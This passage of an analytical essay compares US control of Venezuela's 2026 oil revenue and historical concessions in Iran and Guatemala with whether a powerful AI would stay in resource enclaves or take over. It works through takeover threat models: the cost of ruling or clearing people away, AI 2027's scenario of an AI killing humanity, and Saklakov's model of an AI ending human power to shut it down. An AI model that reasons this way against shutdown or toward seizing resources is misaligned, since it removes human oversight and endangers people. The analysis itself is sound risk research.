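Before KPMG's account appeared, Vigil, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, criticised both governments for this secrecy. Democrats in Congress have asked for an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor. In April a State Department official promised quarterly audits by KPMG, but by July the department described the firm's work as "monitoring". Transparencia Venezuela, an anti-corruption group, has asked the state oil company for details of its 2026 exports, according to Infobae's *Exigen a Delcy Rodríguez precisar cuánto recibió* (2026). In December the New York Times reported that Citibank and another bank had raised money-laundering concerns about payments from the fund. Kurunç (2026) notes in *Venezuela Oil Fund Transfers Raise Bank AML Concerns, NYT Says*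 that the Treasury denied telling banks to ignore the rules.

The State Department told critics that a corrupt elite had looted the oil for years and that the money now benefited the Venezuelan people, EFE reported. The department has a point about the past, since the state oil company has published no revenue figures since 2016. Even a partial account from KPMG gives Venezuelans more information than they had before.

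### Control first, then a share of the oil

Up to September, then, the United States had a great deal of control and kept almost none of the money. It could still steer oil away from Cuba and money away from China, and American buyers took 43 percent of the exports in the early months. Trump had also promised a more direct gain. *Venezuela's Oil Revenues and the Challenge of Transitional Governance*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, quotes him speaking soon after the capture about taking wealth out of the ground, partly as "reimbursement" for damage Venezuela had done to the United States.

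At the end of August Trump announced a deal that would give the United States a share of the oil. Rodríguez's government granted rights over 17 fields to North American Blue Energy Partners, a private company controlled by the Venezuelan businessman Alejandro Betancourt. The fields hold about 65 billion barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. The Pentagon gets a 35 percent stake, and the State Department may buy 20 percent of the output at cost. Washington can also veto appointments to the board, according to the Associated Press's *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal* (2026).

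The White House says the deal grants concessions lasting 100 years, while Rodríguez calls it a 25-year arrangement that leaves Venezuela's sovereignty intact. FDD's Long War Journal's *White House, Caracas release details on historic US-Venezuela oil deal* (2026) reports that she expects the state to receive about $19 per barrel and $209 billion in a first phase. Her figures imply about 11 billion barrels. Over 25 years, that would be 1.2 million barrels a day from these fields alone, slightly more than the whole country produced in July.

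The right to buy at cost could be worth about $4.4 billion a year, before counting the Pentagon's share of the profits. This estimate assumes that the fields reach the 1.5 million barrels a day that Rodríguez has mentioned, and that oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $20 to produce. The State Department could then buy 300,000 barrels a day at $40 a barrel less than the market price. Much depends on whether "cost" includes Venezuelan taxes, and on whether anyone invests the $100 billion that the company has promised to raise.

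In Venezuela, control came before much extraction and helped to produce a contract for it. The shareholding, the veto and the cheap oil look much like the terms Britain obtained from Anglo-Persian in 1914. But Britain never held the Iranian treasury's oil income or approved its spending.

This role in another country's budget has precedents, although the Kleinman Center calls it unprecedented. The Dominican customs receivership was a close one, and American officials supervised Haiti's budget during the occupation that began in 1915. *Bolivarian Twilight*, an essay in Phenomenal World (2026), describes the "recolonization" of Venezuela, with Rodríguez as the local enforcer of American policy. That seems too strong for now, because Rodríguez's government still makes and enforces the laws, taxes the population and runs the prisons. But it must ask Washington every month for its main source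 of foreign money, so it is hardly sovereign in the ordinary sense.

In early December 2026 an adviser to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado said that her government would review oil contracts if she won power. A senior American official replied that any deal the United States had negotiated was "permanent" and that Washington would not tolerate interference, Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 6 December. The adviser then promised to honour all "lawfully executed" contracts with American companies, which leaves some room to dispute which contracts were lawful. Venezuela has not set an election date, and American officials say the vote might not happen until 2028.

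Venezuela reverses Maurer's story in one respect, because the government is trying to draw in the investors. Chevron plans to invest more than $7 billion over five years, but in January the head of ExxonMobil told Trump that the country was "uninvestable" without stronger legal protection. Bob McNally, an energy adviser to President George W. Bush, pointed out in PBS's *What we know about Trump's deal* that a future president could withdraw and that Caracas had already thrown foreign investors out twice.

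### What intervention cost later

The 1953 coup gave the consortium secure access to Iran's oil for about twenty years. The shah ended that security in 1973, before the contract expired, by making the companies hand over the running of the industry and become buyers of the oil. That December he led the push for a steep rise in its price. He owed his throne partly to the coup, but he still stood to gain from better terms, as any ruler of Iran would. He also owned the oil, and his bargaining position had improved, as Vernon's theory predicts.

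The political consequences came later still. In its secret 1954 history of the coup, the CIA had already warned of "blowback", meaning harm to the United States from its own operations. The revolution of 1979 removed the shah. When President Carter admitted him to the United States for medical treatment, many Iranians feared a repeat of 1953. Students seized the American embassy and held 52 Americans for 444 days. The shah's repression over 26 years did at least as much as the coup to cause the revolution. But without the coup, the shah might not have ruled for those years, and the United States would have been less answerable for his repression.

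United Fruit gained little from the 1954 coup in Guatemala. It lost the antitrust case and in 1972 sold its remaining plantations there to Del Monte. Guatemalans suffered far more, in a civil war that lasted from 1960 to 1996. A UN-backed commission estimated that more than 200,000 people were killed, most of them by the state.

The Guatemalan coup first hurt the United States by making its officials overconfident. The CIA modeled its 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba on the Guatemalan operation and used some of the same officers. Che Guevara had been in Guatemala City when Árbenz fell and had concluded that a revolution must replace the old army. Cuba's new government replaced its army, and the new forces defeated the invasion within three days.

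American responsibilities in Venezuela have already grown, though it is too early to know the full consequences for the United States. After two earthquakes killed more than 6,100 people in June, Washington committed over $386 million in aid and sent about 2,000 military personnel, who helped search for survivors and rebuild the main airport. It might have sent help anyway, but it could hardly have refused a government it had chosen. The oil deal creates a much longer commitment, because the Venezuelan concessions are supposed to last 100 years. In Iran, the shah took 19 years to rewrite the consortium's terms.

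## Whether a powerful AI would settle for enclaves

Britain and the United States changed the governments of Iran and Guatemala partly because they did not want to rule those countries themselves. Ruling would have taken officials and soldiers they could not easily spare, and taxpayers at home would have had to pay for it. A very capable AI might face neither limit, since it could run many copies of itself and would not answer to voters. It is therefore unclear whether it would stop at the mines, power stations and factories it needed and leave everyone else to their own governments.

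The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. The AI wants inputs such as energy, minerals and chips, and has no use for people's obedience.
2. These inputs lie in a limited number of places.
3. Buying access to those places costs less than ruling the people around them.
4. The AI can secure those places without ruling anyone else.

If all four are true, the AI would not need to take over the world, even with a decisive strategic advantage. This form of the argument is an inference from the history of concessions, not an established thesis about AI. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it chooses actions likely to get it.

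### How much human work AI still needs

No AI today could get by on energy, minerals and chips alone, because supplying all three takes human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate how long this will last. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people, but admits to not knowing the real number and would like somebody to map the whole supply chain.

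Robots do little of this work so far. In August 2026 Meta was testing robots from three manufacturers in its data centres, for jobs such as swapping network cables and restarting servers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). The robots needed human supervision and could be slower than technicians, according to Techstrong IT. Meanwhile, data centre construction has made skilled tradespeople scarcer and pushed up their wages, Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett report in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (2026). The shortage could delay data centres that already have funding, according to Killian's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (2026).

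General-purpose robots might eventually replace many of these workers, but they would have to be built first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them not yet useful for much. If robots become good at most manual jobs and demand surges at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If production then levelled off at 10 million a year, building 100 million robots would take a decade. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and their estimates mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production.

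Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines this as the point at which AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent. Lee's median guess is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

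Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robot hands, repairs and know-how. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or run nearly as long as a human body between repairs. Much of what chip workers know is also missing from textbooks. Lee thinks that if the entire semiconductor workforce vanished but left its machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's best evidence is that delivery robots and driverless cars spread slowly even after they worked. This is a good reason to expect delays, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen once AI did the engineering.

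Until AI is self-sufficient, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, as Planned Obsolescence points out. But an AI that needs people may not leave them alone. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do as it tells them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes nobody would put up with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human workers at first, to build the robots that later do most of the work.

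The concession companies that needed the most workers, such as United Fruit and the Congo rubber companies, also interfered most in people's lives. By analogy, an AI that depended on tens of millions of workers would care a good deal about whether they obeyed. The claim that an AI wants only inputs is therefore false for now, and would become true only around the time people could no longer bargain by stopping work.

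### Whether the inputs lie in a few places

A copper mine or a power station occupies a small area that its owner can fence off, but making chips requires a chain of very different sites. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several stages at which buyers can't easily switch supplier. ASML, a Dutch company, has a unique position in making the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fastest memory.

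These sites are few, but an AI would need access to all of them at once, and they lie under different governments. Anglo-Persian had a similar problem with the government in Tehran, the Bakhtiari khans and Sheikh Khazal, any of whom could hold up its entire operation.

A chip plant is also harder to seize profitably than an oilfield. If Lee is right about chip workers' knowledge, a plant today would be worth much less without its workers, like the car plant in Frieden's argument. An AI would then have more reason to bargain with Taiwan than with a country that could offer only copper, at least until the AI could run the plants itself.

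The number of places also depends on how much the AI wants. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds to optimists who sometimes say that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need the Earth. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and an AI that enclosed the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share to leave a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. He argues that Arnault would still refuse unless he wanted to give it.

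Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to be content with a little energy. He argues that companies train AI to keep trying until it solves hard problems, and that if one system turned out to be easygoing, they would build a more ambitious one. This is a strong reply to anyone who argues only from the size of the solar system. It has less force for an AI that cannot yet build on that scale, and for which most of the Earth's surface would take more resources to occupy than it yielded. Even so, an owner may take more land than it can use right away, as United Fruit did in Guatemala.

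### What it would cost an AI to rule

In the invented oilfield example, the concession was more profitable than ruling because ruling cost 60 a year and brought in only 20 in taxes. An AI's copies could do the work of officials and its robots the work of police, so ruling might cost it 10 a year instead of 60. Suppose also that it collects no tax because people produce nothing it wants.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly profit |
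|---|---|---|
| Concession | 100 − 16 − 5 | 79 |
| Ruling, at the old cost | 100 + 20 − 60 | 60 |
| Ruling, at the AI's cost and without tax | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Clearing people away, at a cost of 8 | 100 − 8 | 92 |

Ruling now beats the concession by 11, even though the AI has no use for the people it rules. These figures are hypothetical, since no concession company ever had such cheap officials and police. But they show that an AI's lack of interest in taxes and labour is not enough to keep it in an enclave. The companies stayed in theirs largely because ruling was expensive.

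The AI could also remove the people, as paramilitaries did around some Sudanese oil concessions. Removal would save the 16 that the AI pays local rulers and the 5 that it spends on guards and services, so it would beat the concession if it cost less than 21 a year. It would beat ruling if it cost less than 10. These figures assume that the AI gives no weight to people's welfare. If it did, the harm would count against removal, and even moderate concern could outweigh a saving of this size.

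If guarding the site costs an AI 5 and ruling the territory costs 10, local rulers could charge at most 5 for access before the AI did better by taking over. Rulers who understood this would lower their price. The arrangement might still look like an ordinary concession, with a contract and a functioning local government, but the people living there would get very little from it. If the AI could clear them away for 4, it would gain by doing so even if access were free, because clearing them would cost less than guarding the site among them.

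The robots that made ruling cheap would probably make guarding cheap too. If the cost of guarding fell in the same proportion as the cost of ruling, it would drop from 5 to a little under 1. The concession would then yield about 83, still less than the 90 from ruling. At the old price of 16, the concession would yield more than ruling only if ruling still cost more than about 17.

A more patient AI would have a stronger incentive to clear people away, because most of the cost comes at the start while the savings continue. An AI that valued next year's income at 90 percent of this year's would spend up to 210 now to save 21 a year forever. At 99 percent, it would spend up to 2,100.

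### Thompson's model of an AI that taxes

The economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion about patience in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). Thompson applies Olson's theory of the stationary bandit to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish. In the paper's example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people produce the zinc. The AI can take everything they have, or tax them and leave enough for them to keep producing.

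The choice depends on four quantities:

- S is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it taxes people instead.
- s is what it gets in each later period after taking everything, when people have less reason to produce.
- δ is its patience, meaning the value today of one unit due next period. It lies between 0 and 1.

Taxing for ever is worth T ÷ (1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S at once, followed by s in each later period, which adds up to S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

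δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stripping people instead of taxing them. The left-hand side is the output it loses next period as a result, discounted by its patience, δ. Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI gains 60 today and loses 90 next period, so it will tax people if δ is at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. At a patience of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stripping is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stripping is worth 110.

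Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. This is plausible, but patience favors taxing only if the AI also expects to stay in control. Suppose its δ is 0.99 but it sees a 40 percent chance each period that people will shut it down or a rival will replace it. Its effective patience is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, which is too low for taxing to be the better choice. The rebels in eastern Congo turned to plunder for much the same reason.

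Thompson also considers situations in which people are stronger or the AI has less of a stake in their future. If governments can credibly punish theft, for example by cutting off electricity, the AI will trade. If several AIs control different territories, people can flee one that takes too much, so each has reason to take less. If an AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that an AI can confiscate everything only if punishment, exit and patience all fail.

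### Why ore is different from zinc

Thompson's AI spares people because they produce what it wants, but nobody produces the ore in the ground. If the AI can mine a deposit without local help, taking it today does not discourage anyone from producing it tomorrow, so s equals S. The left-hand side of the condition then falls to zero while the right-hand side is still 60, so the condition fails however patient the AI is, and the AI no longer has this reason to hold back.

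The advantage of taxing disappears even before s reaches S. Taxing can be better for the AI only if T is greater than s, because otherwise the AI gets more by taking everything, both now and later. In the example, taxing stops being better once the AI can get 40 a period from the mine after driving everyone away. A robot mine could produce that much even if it were much less productive than the human one.

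Two of Thompson's other protections don't work for ore either. People who flee to a rival AI can take their skills but not the deposit, and people who refuse to produce zinc can't withhold a deposit that already exists. The threat of punishment, which Thompson says applies to raw materials, would still work, but only against an AI weak enough to punish.

These limits follow from Thompson's own assumptions, although Thompson doesn't apply the model to unworked ore. They also depend on automation. As long as mines need miners and chip plants need engineers, driving people away reduces later output, and Thompson's argument is strong. It weakens as each industry automates, probably sooner for mines than for chip plants.

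Thompson briefly discusses an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to what people own. It would have little reason to steal, but it might cause a great deal of pollution or other damage while pursuing its goals. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, if the two sides could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. But it is unclear what people could pay with, since a self-sufficient AI by definition needs none of their labour and could take their land if it wanted it. Self-sufficiency would not make it indifferent to land, because even a factory without workers takes up space.

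### Comparative advantage and the land people live on

People might still have something to sell. Thompson notes that an AI might leave zinc production to people even if it were better at it, because it could use its computing power for more valuable work. This is an example of comparative advantage, where two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

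| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each after trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is bigger in buns. It makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which saves both countries time.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage but denies that it would protect people from a superintelligence. The two-country example assumes that both countries' workers survive and leaves out the cost of keeping them alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay, so their owners sent many of them to slaughter. Comparative advantage also gave Europeans no selfish reason to leave Native Americans on their land, because the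 land could be worth more to Europeans than anything its inhabitants would sell them.

Suppose people on a stretch of land sell an AI goods worth 5 a year to it, while solar panels on the same land would bring it 30. The AI gains more by trading with them than by ignoring them, but it gains even more by taking the land if that costs less than 25 a year. Comparative advantage only compares different uses of people's time, but an AI might want their land, as Anglo-Persian wanted the Lurs' grazing land.

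*On comparative advantage and AGI* agrees that people would still have work that added to total output, even alongside AI that was much better at everything. It also makes the comparison with horses, and concludes that human flourishing would need some mechanism other than comparative advantage. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra goes further and describes a point at which removing people from an industry would raise its output, because dealing with them and feeding them would take more resources than they added. The usual example of comparative advantage seems to rule this out only because it omits these overheads.

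Trade gives people reliable protection only while what they sell is worth more to the AI than their land and upkeep. Nobody knows how long that would last. It could last a long time for work that people value because a person does it, but an AI with no human customers would have no reason to buy such work.

### Whether an AI could secure its sites without ruling

An AI that wanted nothing people had might still see them as a threat. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at every step while it runs. While people control it, they may shut it down at any step. The AI can accept this risk, or it can take a one-off loss to end their control permanently, which Saklakov calls confrontation.

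Suppose the AI values a reward one step away at 99 percent of the same reward now, and faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step under human control. Its future under human control is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 steps of reward. After a confrontation, without that risk, its future would be worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99 steps. Confrontation therefore benefits the AI if the resulting losses are less than about 48.75 steps of reward.

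Saklakov's result depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI would need at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt itself sacrificed no reward. If the risk of shutdown were 0.1 percent per step instead of 1 percent, the AI would give up only about 8 steps of reward for confrontation, and would need a 92 percent chance of success for an attempt that sacrificed no reward. By this reasoning, people who rarely shut an AI down give it less reason to fight them, but they may also have given up the means of stopping one that turns out to be dangerous.

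Saklakov argues that no peaceful arrangement is stable if an AI would lose nothing by confronting people and they know it, because they will try to shut it down first. Saklakov represents a well-aligned AI as one that values people's welfare enough that it would lose by confronting them. But for peace to hold, people would have to be able to tell which sort of AI they were dealing with.

An AI might be able to end the risk of shutdown without ruling everyone, by protecting a few data centres and keeping backups elsewhere. But guards at a site can't protect it from decisions made in a capital, as the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company found when Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. Robots around a data centre could not stop a government from cutting off its electricity or its supply of new chips. An AI that relied on outside suppliers would therefore need some influence over the governments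 that could cut them off. A self-sufficient AI would have much less need to influence governments or to keep people alive.

People could also build a rival AI. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its makers would consider it a failure and build another, which might want the first one's resources. An AI that settled for enclaves would therefore have to accept the risk of a rival or control what people did with their computers.

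A powerful AI might be able to stop people from building dangerous AI without governing the rest of their lives. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, so it could monitor those suppliers and leave courts, schools and taxes to local governments. This would be somewhat like US control of Venezuela's oil money, which leaves most of the governing to the Venezuelan government. The comparison is speculative, and it would not hold if people learned to build dangerous AI with chips they already had.

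If rival AIs already existed, people could in some cases play them off against each other, as Khazal did when he borrowed from a German firm. In Thompson's model, people could also benefit from such rivalry, provided they can move. But two AIs that wanted the same deposit might each occupy the country around it to keep the other out, as rival empires had reason to do.

### Whether AI would leave the human economy

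An AI might instead separate from the human economy and find its resources elsewhere. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that most discussions of conflict wrongly assume that an AI has to control the Earth to be safe from people. It could build an industrial base in space. Machines don't need air or farmland, and Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful metals.

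At first, the AI would import precision parts and specialised tools from Earth and use local material for heavy construction. It would then make more and more of the parts itself. In Saklakov's terms, the risk of shutdown would fall as the AI came to depend less on people. An early fight would set the AI back especially badly because it would cut the AI off from factories it still needed. Potapov concludes that even an AI that cared nothing for people could become independent faster by cooperating.

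The early stages would look much like a concession, with the AI paying for access to human industry. Potapov thinks the project might take several decades to a century, which would give people time to improve their oversight. But people might not be able to convincingly promise continued cooperation, and the AI might not be able to prove that it would not exploit them. Potapov doesn't claim that the plan would make an AI benevolent.

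The argument gives a stronger reason for an AI not to attack early than for it to leave people alone later. An AI with its own industry in space would have less to fear from people, but they would also be less able to deter it. It could still want the Earth's resources if they were cheaper than those in space for some purposes, or want to prevent people from building a rival. While building that industry, it would also need more mines and power stations on Earth.

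Separation also has a financial side. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy with ordinary capital, human labour and artificial labour to find when automation could pay for its own upkeep and further progress without people saving part of their wages. Before that point, an AI that impoverished workers would lose some of its own funding. Afterwards, it could grow even as their wages shrank. AI might reach this threshold before it was physically self-sufficient, while it still needed people to repair its machines.

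### Takeover compared with the next best option

Most of these arguments concern whether taking over would benefit an AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends comparing takeover with the AI's best peaceful alternative. The choice depends on how much more the AI would gain by succeeding, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and whether the AI objects to the methods. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that a takeover would be easy and could happen in many ways. If that assumption is wrong, the AI faces a harder choice.

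An enclave is one such alternative. In the oilfield example, the concession brings in 79 and ruling brings in 90. If a failed attempt to rule left the AI with nothing, the attempt would be worth making only with more than an 88 percent chance of success. A company or a state would seldom have such good odds, but an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have them almost by definition.

Much also depends on what else the AI could gain by taking over. If a takeover would bring it 1,000 a year from resources worldwide, it would do better to attempt one whenever its chance of success exceeded 7.9 percent. People could make the peaceful option more attractive by charging less for access. If they lowered the price from 16 to 6, the concession would yield 89, and an AI that wanted only this one field would need a nearly 99 percent chance of success before it preferred to fight. For an AI that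 hoped to gain 1,000, the same discount would raise the required chance only to 8.9 percent.

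## What growing AI-run enclaves would mean for people outside them

An AI with a concession on one oilfield might treat its neighbours much as the Anglo-Persian Oil Company treated most Iranians, leaving them their own rulers and most of their land. It would be far more dangerous if the amount of land it wanted doubled every year. Even if it never attacked anyone, people outside could lose their livelihoods or their influence over the future.

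*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination means holding illegitimate power over them, so that the AI can make them do things they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means taking away their ability to build a good life, for example by depriving them of food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

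An AI would have reason to dominate people if it could use their labour or if they threatened it. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where the AI is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Taking resources has no such upper limit on ability, so a very capable AI could ignore people entirely and still incapacitate them by building on the land they farm. It could also leave them the whole Earth while running the rest of the galaxy, which would disenfranchise them, though Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

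The effect on people outside an AI-run enclave depends largely on whether the AI has broadly scoped goals, which cover such large areas and long periods that more resources always help achieve them. Bales considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative. But an enclave might also grow because its human owners want it to. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects countries and companies that control automated factories to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind each other.

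### The special economic zones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about AI-run enclaves that outgrow their boundaries, with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". It draws on current trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is a set of concrete guesses, not evidence of what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

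In the race ending, an American company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. By mid-2028, a successor to this AI advises senior officials in Washington. The United States and China create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual regulations. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs move there for the high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy could double in about a year without outside trade.

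The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so new ones open around the world. Most people outside live on a generous basic income. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean, and the AI easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people too great an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

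The AI had already captured the governments outside these zones, so the zones were never enclaves in the way that Abadan was. Officials let the AI expand, much as the Bakhtiari khans sold land on which other people grazed their animals. We can learn little from the story about an AI without that political influence, but it illustrates how an enclave could expand legally at every step.

The dates are also hard to reconcile with a doubling time of a year. The zones are full about 20 months after they are created, and yearly doubling would make them only about three times as large in that time. A thousandfold expansion would require doubling every two months. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that robot economies might eventually double in weeks, as some plants and insects do. If the million robots a month are humanoids, that is more than Denain and Rivière think factories run by people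 could plausibly make by the end of 2030.

### How quickly doubling fills the land

Suppose that AI-run zones cover 0.01 percent of the world's land, roughly the area of Connecticut, and double in area every year.

| Years from the start | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 12 | 41% |
| 13 | 82% |
| 13.3 | 100% |

The zones cover all the land after about 13.3 doublings, and half of it one year earlier. After ten years, 90 percent of the land is still outside them, so people looking at a map might see little reason to hurry. If governments then took two years to agree on a halt and enforce it, the zones would have reached 41 percent.

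Conflict would probably start before the land ran out. Deserts, bare rock and ice cover very roughly 30 percent of the land. Zones that took only these areas would fill them in about eleven and a half years and then have to stop or expand into farmland, forests and towns.

Output can grow faster than area, since factories can have more floors and use their space better. If output doubled every year and output per square kilometre doubled every three years, the zones would double in area every 18 months. They would cover the land in about 20 years instead of 13.

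### Whether an economy could double every year

The world economy now takes about twenty years to double. Binder estimates the fastest an automated economy could grow by using its output to build more of everything it needs, including robot workers. The estimate uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would hardly change, because they make up a small part of total output.

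Such an economy could grow so fast because its factories could make the robots that run them. Today a new factory is useless without people to run it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that built its own workers could put nearly all its output into expansion. The calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. But it also assumes they can do every job in these industries, and nobody has built such a system yet.

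Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Denain and Rivière report that building a new factory takes at best 6 to 9 months in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. Urgency can speed up production, as it did during the Second World War, when American output of fighter planes went from growing by 25 percent a year to nearly tripling every year. But wartime governments could convert existing car factories, and production fell sharply as soon as the demand ended.

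Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. This is a good answer if most workers can learn the remaining task, but a weaker one if it needs rare skills, such as those of chip engineers.

### Minerals, energy and heat

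*The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, offers the guess that resource shortages won't stop this growth, because economies have always found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved mining. A reader objected that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where a population grows until the land can barely feed it. The objection is fair, since most economies escaped this limit only in the last few centuries.

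Binder expects minerals to last well beyond the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil, however, would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years to double, and at that rate the zones in the example would take about 27 years to cover the land.

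Heat sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Between six and seven doublings would raise energy use a hundredfold. If that energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After between 12 and 13 doublings, the economy would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need a lot of land.

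These limits would eventually stop growth on Earth, but probably too late to protect people. Machines can keep working at temperatures that would ruin harvests, and an economy a hundred times the size of today's could crowd people out long before it reached its own limits.

Space has far more room than Earth, and an AI might find it easier to use asteroids than to fight over farmland. But it would have to build its first rockets and their fuel plants on Earth. Exponential growth would also fill the new room quickly. Another planet with as much land as Earth would allow one more doubling. An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth could double only 31 more times before it needed all of the Sun's energy. At this pace, space would delay a shortage by decades. It would protect people for longer only if the AI had some other reason to leave Earth alone.

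### Why human concessions grew more slowly

Markets, capital and labour all limited how much the concession companies wanted to produce. Demand for bananas was limited, so a company that grew too many would drive down its own price. The oil companies in the 1954 consortium likewise limited how much oil they took from Iran. A new field or plantation had to earn enough to satisfy investors, who could invest elsewhere. It also needed workers, and United Fruit had to attract them with houses and schools.

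An automated zone could build its own workers and put its profits into more factories without paying a dividend. It wouldn't need many outside customers if most of what it made went into its own expansion. But the AI or its owners would have to want that expansion. A zone that existed to sell things to people would have to stop growing when they had bought all they wanted or could afford.

### The intelligence curse

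AI-run zones could change how governments treat people long before land ran out. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI does the work, rulers can live on what it produces, much as the rulers of a rentier state live on oil, and they have no financial reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would gain nothing by paying for schools.

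Such a change would be visible in public accounts. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, company taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards similar reliance on AI revenue as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil will run out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people as officials and soldiers, and AI might replace both. Losing soldiers may be the more serious change, because an army can refuse orders or let a hated government fall. Robot armies could also concentrate power again, as in ancient warfare, when bronze was scarce and a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Power became less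 concentrated after iron armed whole infantry armies.

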